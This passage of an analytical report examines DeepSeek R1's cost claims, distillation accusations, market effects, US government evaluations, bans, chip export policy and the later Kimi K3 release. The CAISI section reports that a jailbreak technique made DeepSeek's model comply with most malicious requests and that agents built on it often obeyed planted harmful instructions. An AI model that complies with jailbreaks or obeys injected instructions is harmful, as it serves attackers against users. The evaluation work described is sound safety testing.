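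### Which claims about $6 million were fair

DeepSeek stated plainly in the V3 report that its figure left out earlier research and experiments. That research included the memory-saving technique introduced with V2, which took a team several months to develop, according to Patel and colleagues. The figure also excludes salaries, chip purchases, and any failed attempts before the final run. Similarly, the $294,000 figure for R1 does not seem to include DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the V3 figure "misleading" because of such omissions, but those who misled investors were mostly people who repeated the number without DeepSeek's explanation.

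Patel and colleagues also put the cost of all DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. These are one firm's estimates, and they depend on its disputed count of about 50,000 chips. DeepSeek also shared the servers with its parent company, High-Flyer, which used them for trading. Some news reports then overstated what the model had cost. TechSpot, for instance, presented the $1.6 billion as the true cost behind the $5.576 million, although a company can use the same servers for many models over several years.

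| Claim | Fair? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million | Yes | Correct at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and Epoch AI found the hours plausible |
| R1 cost about $6 million to train | Roughly | V3's run and R1's own training together come to $5.87 million, but in January nobody outside DeepSeek knew the second part |
| DeepSeek developed R1 for $6 million | No | Leaves out research, staff and chips |
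| DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions | No | Compares one training run with whole companies' spending |
| R1 really cost $1.6 billion | No | Charges one model for all the servers |

Many people also treated DeepSeek's low prices as evidence of low costs. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. Epoch AI thought most of this 27-fold difference came from OpenAI's profit margin, since DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to cost. The lower price did not mean that R1 needed only a twenty-seventh as many chips as o1.

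### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's models?

On 29 January 2025 OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately distilled" its models, which would mean training on their answers without permission. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. Neither published any evidence at the time.

When *Nature*'s referees asked, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from web pages containing many answers by OpenAI's models, but said they had not added such material on purpose. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging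 Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure it was true, but thought other laboratories' results showed that DeepSeek's method worked well enough without examples from OpenAI's models.

The most useful part of o1, its full reasoning, would also have been hard to copy because OpenAI showed users only the final answers. DeepSeek is therefore less likely to have taken R1's reasoning from o1. It could still have trained V3 on OpenAI's ordinary answers, and it has not released the data that would settle this.

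The accusations became more specific in February 2026, when OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through other companies' services to hide the source of their requests, according to The News. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax and Moonshot accounted for nearly all of the exchanges. DeepSeek had mainly used Claude to grade answers during reinforcement learning, according to Just Security's summary.

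These claims come from competitors who want the government to act, and no court or independent body has tested them. But both companies can see their own customers' records, so they are better placed than outsiders to notice such behaviour. The behaviour they described in 2026 mostly involves later models, so it is weak evidence of how DeepSeek trained R1.

Copying would not have made R1 any less capable. But if DeepSeek needed OpenAI's output to build R1, the $6 million figure left out part of the real cost, which was the money OpenAI had spent on its own models. In that case, someone would still have to buy large numbers of chips to move the frontier forward.

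### The fall in technology shares

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the economist Marco Taboga (2026) measures how share prices responded to R1 and a later Chinese model. DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, but he finds that prices moved mainly between the market close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January. By then people had seen how popular the app was and had read outside analyses of the model.

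Nvidia fell 17.0 per cent, losing almost $600 billion in market value, and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1 per cent. The wider market fell far less, with the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 down 3.0 per cent and the S&P 500 index of large American companies down 1.5 per cent. Some of Nvidia's biggest customers gained, with Meta up 1.9 per cent and Amazon up 0.2 per cent. One would expect this pattern if investors thought AI was about to become cheaper, which would hurt companies that sell chips and help some of those that buy them.

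Taboga warns that these figures are "not estimates of causal effects". Companies were announcing earnings at the same time, and he had to choose partly by judgement which days to count. Other news could have made the fall larger or smaller than R1 alone would have, so nobody can say exactly how many of the 17 points Nvidia's shares lost were due to DeepSeek. Still, commentators at the time blamed DeepSeek, and it is hard to think of another reason for so sudden a drop.

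The delay is odd if investors were reacting to DeepSeek's costs, since V3's cost figure was already a month old and the January paper on R1 gave none. R1 did show that a cheap base model could become a very good reasoning model. But the main change between 20 and 27 January was that many more people had heard of DeepSeek.

### Does cheaper AI need fewer chips?

Investors reasoned that demand for chips depends on how much AI work people want and how many chips each piece of work takes. If DeepSeek had shown how to do the work with a tenth of the chips, they thought, Nvidia would sell far fewer, and the technology companies had planned to buy too many.

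The conclusion follows only if the amount of work stays about the same. If each task needs a tenth of the chips but people run more than ten times as many tasks, demand for chips rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

AI companies had good reason to expect something similar. Amodei said that developers put any savings back into training better models, because a better model is worth so much to them. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". The spread of reasoning models would also raise demand for compute, since they use more of it for each answer. Patel and colleagues reported at the end of January that DeepSeek's popularity was already pushing up the price of renting Nvidia's chips.

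Later figures mostly support them. Taboga estimates weekly token traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many AI models. The American column counts only closed models (those with private weights) from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of four American laboratories (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
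| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total use grew about 14-fold in the first year and 109-fold in eighteen months. Taboga also reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew by 86 per cent, from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

OpenRouter is only one service, used mainly by developers who like to switch between models, so its data probably exaggerate both the growth of AI use and the shift away from the American laboratories. Nvidia's revenue is better evidence about chips. It shows that demand did not shrink, but not what demand would have been without DeepSeek. With revenue up by 86 per cent in a year, it is not very persuasive to argue that investors were right to sell because Nvidia then grew more slowly than its share price had implied.

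Some investors may have reasoned, more plausibly, that if a competitor can match an expensive model within months and give it away, the company that paid for the first one may never earn its money back, and may then buy fewer chips. The OpenRouter figures give this some support, since the four American laboratories kept their share for a year after R1 and then lost most of it. But use of their closed models grew almost 40-fold over the eighteen months, which gave them good reason to keep buying chips.

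Investors were right that R1 was a serious competitor and that AI was getting cheaper. Those who sold Nvidia because they expected demand for chips to fall were wrong, at least up to the spring of 2026. Their sales count as an overreaction in the sense used here, because they probably wouldn't have sold for that reason if they had known how cheaper models would affect demand.

### The US government's tests of DeepSeek's models

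DeepSeek's own scores were not enough to establish how far behind it was after R1. The main official attempt to measure the gap came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an AI-testing office in the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025. It had tested R1, an updated R1 from May and the newer V3.1 against four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. One American model did about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 per cent less on average.

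The safety results were worse. When the testers used a common trick for getting round a model's restrictions, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to obey harmful instructions planted in their work. In its own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company found that R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of 1,120 questions, against 9.0 per cent for o1. The R1 figure is for the model without the separate filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service, and anyone who downloads the weights also gets the model without that filter.

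Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put the results in political terms, saying they showed that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". The tests showed a clear American lead, but CAISI did not say how long it would take DeepSeek to close it, so "far behind" could mean a few months or several years. The comparison also included the original R1, which was already eight months old, so V3.1 is the fairer guide to what DeepSeek could do at the time.

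CAISI (2026) did estimate the gap in months in its second report, concluding on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and was the most capable Chinese model it had tested. That meant V4 did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier.

To combine its tests into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

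probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converted the abilities into a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so if V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

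DeepSeek's own report made V4 look much closer, about level with American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On three mathematics contests V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent, within a few points of GPT-5.5. But on CAISI's private software test it solved 44 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 78 per cent. The scores were 46 and 79 per cent on a largely private test of abstract reasoning, and 32 and 71 per cent in cybersecurity.

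CAISI took some sensible precautions. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test to check that it was running the model properly. Private tests are also harder to train for, so if DeepSeek had tuned V4 to well-known public tests, on purpose or not, the weakness would appear on the private ones.

The eight-month estimate is still less exact than it sounds. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, and one of them, abstract reasoning, rested on a single test. It calculated V4's cybersecurity score from only a sample of the tasks. A single number also describes V4 poorly, because the model was almost level with the leader in mathematics and far behind in cybersecurity. Different weights would therefore have produced a different gap. Outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, and CAISI had not yet published a full account of its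 method. CAISI's parent department also runs the chip controls and had publicly celebrated the previous result.

Other estimates, however, make a lag of eight months believable. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, and Amodei had put V3 seven to ten months behind. R1 came out only four months after the o1 preview, so it may have been an unusually quick success in a new field, as he and Patel and colleagues suspected at the time.

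V4 was still cheap, but not remarkably so. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model of similar ability and price, on seven tests. V4 cost less on five, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above it.

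## What did governments and AI companies do after R1?

R1 led directly to bans on DeepSeek's products and probably pushed OpenAI to publish model weights again. The alarm over R1 came after many other measures that look like responses to it, including the vast American data-centre plans and the repeal of President Joe Biden's AI safety order. R1 only gave supporters of those measures a new argument. The alarm had no consistent effect on chip export controls, the policy R1 called most into question. The Trump administration tightened the controls in April 2025, began to loosen them in July, and by November 2026 was doing both at once.

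### Decisions that came before the alarm

On 13 January 2025, in its last full week, the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced American AI chips most countries could buy. The rule was meant to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries (Meyer 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended it by saying that the United States was only six to 18 months ahead of China in AI, according to WFIN's *DeepSeek fallout*. Epoch AI later measured an average gap of seven months, which is within Sullivan's range, so at least one senior official had a roughly accurate view of Chinese AI before R1 appeared.

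On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, President Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The next day he announced Stargate, under which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and other investors planned to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centres over four years. He promised investment "at levels that nobody has really ever seen before" (*Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump, 2025). On 23 January, four days before technology shares fell on 27 January, he gave his advisers 180 days to write a national AI plan.

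The alarm over DeepSeek cannot have caused any of these decisions, but Chinese competition in general may have, since Sullivan gave it as a reason for the chip rule.

### Congress and the White House

On the Monday of the market fall, Trump told House Republicans in a speech that R1 was a "wake-up call" for American technology companies. The Hill's *Trump* reports that he also thought it could be "very much a positive development", because companies might get the same results for less money. Six days earlier he had celebrated how much they would spend. On the same Monday he threatened tariffs of up to 100 per cent on chips from Taiwan, to bring chip factories to the United States. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at the University of Oxford, told Meyer that such tariffs would make the planned data centres much more expensive.

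Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was more alarmed. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he said that DeepSeek's news "makes it all but official" that China was catching up, and that a country that fell behind in AI would fall behind everywhere. He asked Republicans to join him in passing legislation and spending money. He also pointed out that AI had been one of his priorities in the previous Congress, so R1 strengthened a case he was already making. Other senators were calmer. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said the country was "on the right track", according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*.

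Schumer did not get a large new programme. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), most of the AI legislation Congress has passed since late 2022 has been in the annual defence bill, and this was still true in 2025.

Two days after the market fall, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the most drastic proposal, a bill to ban all trade in AI technology with China. It would also have stopped American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and from investing in Chinese AI. His office presented the bill as a response to DeepSeek in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). Gupta and Reddie argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025) that it could damage American research. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee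 on the day Hawley introduced it, the last action recorded in wtfvote.us' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025).

A much milder version of Hawley's investment ban became law in December 2025 as part of the defence bill. It gave the Treasury clear authority to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips, and authorised $150 million a year for two years to run the scheme. Kraus connects the law with an order that Biden issued in 2023, so Congress was strengthening a policy that was older than R1.

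The longest official criticism of DeepSeek came from the bipartisan House Select Committee on China, which published its findings on 16 April in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, training on material unlawfully taken from American models, and using over 60,000 Nvidia chips, some of which it might have obtained by evading export controls. It also said that DeepSeek manipulated more than 85 per cent of its responses to suppress subjects such as democracy and Taiwan. That figure presumably refers to responses to questions about those subjects, since most people use chatbots for other things.

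The committee put the American lead at about three months, not the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. Three months is close to the gap between OpenAI's first reasoning model and DeepSeek's, but Epoch AI's average gap since 2023 is more than twice as long. Sullivan's range from before the alarm has proved more accurate. The committee recommended stronger chip controls, better enforcement, and preparation for "strategic surprise related to advanced AI", according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*.

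### Bans on DeepSeek's products

Governments began banning DeepSeek within days of the market fall. Mercer and colleagues report that the US Navy gave "security and ethical" reasons for its ban and that Italy's privacy regulator was investigating how the app handled personal data. DeepSeek had also left a database open on the internet, which let researchers read more than a million chat histories.

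| Where | When | What the ban covered |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy | January 2025 | any use by its personnel |
| Italy | January 2025 | the service for the whole country, pending an investigation |
| Taiwan | January 2025 | government agencies and critical infrastructure |
| Australia | February 2025 | federal government devices and systems |
| Czechia | July 2025 | DeepSeek's products throughout the state administration |
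| US intelligence agencies | December 2025 | DeepSeek's app on national security systems |
| US Defence Department | December 2025 | all models from DeepSeek and from companies linked to its funder |

R1 clearly caused these bans, because few officials had any reason to think about DeepSeek before its app became popular. But the bans do not fit the definition of an overreaction. A government worried about where its employees' data goes would worry however good the model was, so knowing more about R1's abilities would not have changed its decision.

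The bans differ in how well they match the risk. DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to servers in China, but an organisation that downloads the weights can run the model on its own computers without sending data elsewhere. The Czech cybersecurity agency exempted models run locally without contact with DeepSeek's servers. The ban for the US Defence Department covers the models themselves, which is harder to justify on grounds of data protection. However, a downloaded model can still give censored answers or follow malicious instructions, as CAISI's tests suggested.

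Some members of Congress wanted a ban across the whole federal government. The No Adversarial AI Act would have required a federal council to publish a list of AI from companies associated with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and barred executive agencies from using anything on it, according to ExecutiveGov. The bans in the December 2025 defence act are much narrower, covering only the Defence Department and the intelligence agencies and naming only DeepSeek and related companies. The act requires the defence secretary merely to consider restricting other developers from hostile countries.

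None of this stopped private use. NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint November report with the China committee that American companies, from start-ups to some of the largest, were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, adaptable and good.

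### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Trump had ordered the plan before R1 caused alarm, so R1 could only have influenced its contents. The most likely effects were on the plan's policies for open models and for testing Chinese models.

The plan encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models, partly because businesses and researchers around the world might otherwise build on Chinese ones. Biden's Commerce Department had already advised against restricting open weights a year earlier, but R1 showed that a Chinese company could publish one of the best models available, which made American open models look more like a national interest. Two weeks after R1's release, Yasir Atalan of CSIS had proposed tax credits for private investment in open-source AI, arguing that this would help small companies and strengthen American technology.

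The plan also ordered CAISI to evaluate the most capable Chinese models and publish the results. According to NIST, CAISI's wider tasks include comparing American and rival systems, tracking how many people use foreign ones, and looking for security flaws and "malign foreign influence". Its first evaluation, in September 2025, therefore covered politics as well as ability. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

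The order to CAISI is easy to defend whatever one thinks of R1. Testing costs little compared with data centres or lost chip sales, and it can show that a rival is weaker or stronger than people fear. Its value depends on whether officials report the results honestly, and the commerce secretary's claim that "American AI dominates" gives some reason to doubt that they will.

### R1 as an argument against safety rules

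David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that R1 proved Trump had been right to revoke Biden's safety order. He thought the order had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. But Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies.

The argument is also weak because R1 is not evidence that Biden's order slowed American companies down. The order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests, but did not limit what they could train. OpenAI released the first reasoning model while the order was in force, and had shown a stronger one, o3, before R1 came out.

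OpenAI advised the White House on the AI Action Plan in March 2025. It wrote that DeepSeek showed that America's lead in AI was narrow and shrinking, and asked the federal government to protect AI companies from the growing number of state laws. Members of Congress then tried to suspend state regulation of AI for ten years, citing competition from China as one reason. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the measure from a budget bill.

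Others drew the opposite lesson. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired an international report on AI safety published that January, warned that a closer race could lead companies to neglect safety. Both sides could cite R1 as evidence that the American lead had shrunk, but they disagreed about what that should mean for regulation.

### What AI companies did

None of the biggest spenders cut their budgets after R1, which suggests that their executives did not believe it had made large collections of chips unnecessary. Microsoft had said early in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year, and on 24 January Meta had announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025. In the two weeks after the market fall, Alphabet, which owns Google, announced about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. In April Meta raised its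 range to between $64 billion and $72 billion.

One reasonable argument for spending less was that a "fast follower" could capture much of the gain, so being first might not be worth spending perhaps ten times as much. Trager, quoted by Meyer, said investors were selling because they believed a follower could do this, but added that nobody knew whether it was true. Itamar Friedman, who runs the Israeli company Qodo, gave the main reason to keep building. He said that efficiency gains eventually run out, and anyone who wants more work done then needs more chips. The companies acted as though Friedman was right, and demand for chips over the next year supported their decision. The boom continued after R1, but R1 didn't start it, because most of the companies' plans predated the alarm.

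R1 had a clearer effect on products. On the day of the market fall, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and said that his company would bring some releases forward. Mercer and colleagues reported in February that OpenAI had cut its prices twice in recent days. OpenAI had said in December that its o3-mini reasoning model would come out around the end of January, so it is doubtful that the model, released on 31 January, was a response to DeepSeek, as Mercer and colleagues describe it. R1 may still have affected how OpenAI offered the model. OpenAI let people use o3-mini for free, and a week later it began to show them more of the model's reasoning. R1 already displayed its own reasoning in full.

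OpenAI's return to open weights is the change R1 most plausibly caused. The company had published no open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 31 January, answering questions online, Altman said he thought it had been "on the wrong side of history" about this, though not all his colleagues agreed and it was not their top priority. In August OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Taboga also lists open-weight releases among American laboratories' responses to R1. Other Chinese companies published strong open models between January and August, so by then OpenAI was responding to more than one competitor.

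### Chip exports from April 2025 to November 2026

After the October 2023 rules stopped sales of the H800, the chip DeepSeek had used, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 too. David Feith, a former Trump official, explains that the H20's memory could deliver data unusually fast, which made the chip useful for running AI models on a large scale.

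R1 had made the H20 more important, because reasoning models need a lot of compute for each answer and Chinese companies were hurrying to offer DeepSeek's models. In the week of the market fall, the press was already reporting that officials were discussing limits on the chip. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the China committee's report came out as the restriction took effect, but Nvidia said that the government had told it of the decision a week earlier. R1, rather than the report, therefore probably brought the restriction forward.

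The ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China lasted three months, until the administration told Nvidia in July that it could resume sales. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* attributes the reversal to intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, connected it to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth minerals, and also argued that selling Chinese developers a second-rate American chip would keep them dependent on American technology. About a week after the reversal, the AI Action Plan called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. In August the government announced that it would take 15 per cent of the revenue from the H20 sales.

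In December 2025 Trump went further by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Schumer, in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump's Reckless Decision*, accused him of "selling out America". In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing licences for such chips by default and began judging each application separately, as Roy (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. In the new rule, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described the change as consistent with maintaining American technological superiority, which was much the same reason officials had given for restricting chips.

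Many in Congress disagreed. The GAIN AI Act, an amendment to the defence bill, would have made American chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones, but negotiators left it out, according to MeriTalk. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress 30 days to block any licence to sell advanced AI chips to an adversary. Tech Policy Press reports that the bill would also forbid sales of anything more powerful than the H200, and that it brought its Republican sponsor, Brian Mast, into conflict with Nvidia.

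For months the new policy had little practical effect. A Commerce Department official told the House that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that on 14 July another department official, Jeffrey Kessler, spoke of "minimal exports" so far. This was partly because the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying the chips.

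By November 2026 Kessler had pressed his staff at the Commerce Department to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But on 16 November the department issued an emergency rule to make it harder for Chinese companies to train models on American chips in other countries' data centres. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that exporters would need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Lutnick thought chips sold there were especially likely to end up elsewhere. The rule resembles one that Biden issued in January 2025 and Trump's officials dropped that May.

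### Did R1 show that the chip controls had failed?

People who thought the controls had failed argued that the chip shortage forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. The legal scholar Angela Zhang wrote in Project Syndicate that the restrictions had spurred the innovations they were meant to prevent. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said DeepSeek had shattered an "illusion" that the controls could hold back Chinese AI. Huang, whose company was losing sales, called the controls a failure in May 2025.

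A plausible mechanism supports this view. To comply with the 2022 rules, Nvidia had made the H800 slower than its best chips at exchanging data with other chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software so that their H800s spent less time waiting for each other. They would have had less need for it with unrestricted chips.

Defenders of the controls answered that R1 tested only the looser rules in force before October 2023, when DeepSeek could still buy the H800. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 per cent and might need another year or two to have a real effect. Amodei of Anthropic argued that the controls mattered more after R1, because companies would put any savings into better models. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, had himself named the chip bans as his problem.

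Liang's statement counts against the claim that the controls backfired. A shortage can make engineers more inventive and still leave their company worse off than it would have been with more chips. American companies also cut their costs quickly without a shortage, so some of DeepSeek's efficiency would probably have come anyway. Anyone who says the controls backfired would have to argue that DeepSeek would have built a weaker model with better hardware, and Liang evidently did not think so.

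R1 shows that the export controls could not prevent a Chinese company from building a model close to the best. Atalan of CSIS took a position between the two camps. He thought the controls could not stop innovation but would limit how many people Chinese companies could serve, because running a model for millions of users takes many chips even if the model was cheap to train. He wanted narrower rules and better enforcement against smuggling.

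The China committee's allegation, if true, would weaken both arguments. If DeepSeek had 60,000 Nvidia chips and obtained some of them illegally, it was less short of chips than its admirers believed, and the rules were easier to evade than their defenders had hoped. But the number of chips is disputed, and DeepSeek needed only 2,048 H800s at a time to train V3.

Bresnick's forecast offers a better test of the export controls than R1 itself. If the controls were going to have a real effect within a year or two, Chinese models should have started to fall further behind during 2026. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind, close to Epoch AI's earlier average of seven. This is mild evidence against the forecast, but it isn't conclusive, because the United States had resumed H20 sales in the meantime and Chinese companies could use chips in other countries.

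Few officials seem to have changed their minds. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares what American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek. American officials treated the model as proof that chips were leaking to China and that the United States needed tighter controls and faster construction of data centres. Xinhua treated it as proof that a blockade had failed. Engineers on the Chinese website Zhihu were less triumphant, and noted that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. These writings are good evidence of how officials justified policies, but weaker evidence of why they adopted them.

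### China's response

Chinese leaders noticed DeepSeek before most Americans did. On 20 January 2025, the day of R1's release, Liang attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business people for their views on government policy. On 17 February he was among the company founders who met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, along with Jack Ma of Alibaba and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei. Xi was trying to reassure private companies after several years of harsh regulation and would probably have held such a meeting without R1, but R1 is the most likely reason that the founder of a small AI company was invited.

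Official approval reportedly came with limits on travel. In late February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be arrested. In March *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. Neither the company nor the government confirmed these reports.

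Local governments, hospitals and state-owned companies rushed to install DeepSeek's models in February and March 2025. Open weights made this change possible by letting each organisation run the model itself. The national policy behind it began ten months before R1, in March 2024, when Li announced an "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for the initiative, including the use of AI agents and smart devices by more than 70 per cent of the population or market by 2027. R1 made such targets look more achievable and gave officials a Chinese product to recommend.

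The Chinese government also made DeepSeek's practice of publishing model weights a national strategy. DeepSeek had been doing this since before the government took much interest in the company. The State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who hoped that cheap exports would make foreign users dependent on Chinese technology. The policy may not last, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

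China had been trying to replace American chips for years before R1, and continued afterward. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chip contained hidden security flaws, then discouraged companies from buying it. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that regulators responded similarly to the H200, telling companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026.

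In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips. According to the report, the attempt failed and delayed the model's launch, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

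## Was the alarm over Kimi K3 in July 2026 handled differently?

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored close to the best American ones. Within days commentators announced that the American lead in AI was gone. Testers checked that claim much faster than they had in 2025, with independent scores after one day and official cybersecurity results after a week. Investors sold Nvidia less heavily than they had over R1, though they also had less reason to sell. The political argument changed least. Officials again made accusations without publishing evidence, and people again used a Chinese model to support positions they already held.

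### What K3 could do and what it cost

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It is also a mixture-of-experts model and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Moonshot sold access to the model immediately and promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results on 17 July. K3 scored 57 on the firm's index of general ability, third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The best open-weight model until then, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, had scored 51, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 44. K3 came second to Fable 5 on a private test of long office projects. But on a test of factual knowledge, its rate of made-up answers was 51 per cent, up from 39 per cent for Moonshot's previous model.

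Moonshot's own figures were similar. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the company's 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot admitted in its launch post that K3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 overall (Dubach, 2026, *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*).

Taboga compares what the models cost to use. The third column is the cost of putting each model through all of Artificial Analysis's tests.

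| Model | Price of a million output tokens | Cost of the full set of tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3's tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 used about twice as many as a typical model to finish the tests, so running the whole set cost only 29 per cent less. Artificial Analysis's figures at launch showed a smaller saving, 94 cents a task against $1.04. R1's tokens had cost a twenty-seventh as much as o1's. Taboga calls K3 "a near-frontier model priced like one". It was the slowest of the models he compared.

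### The first verdicts

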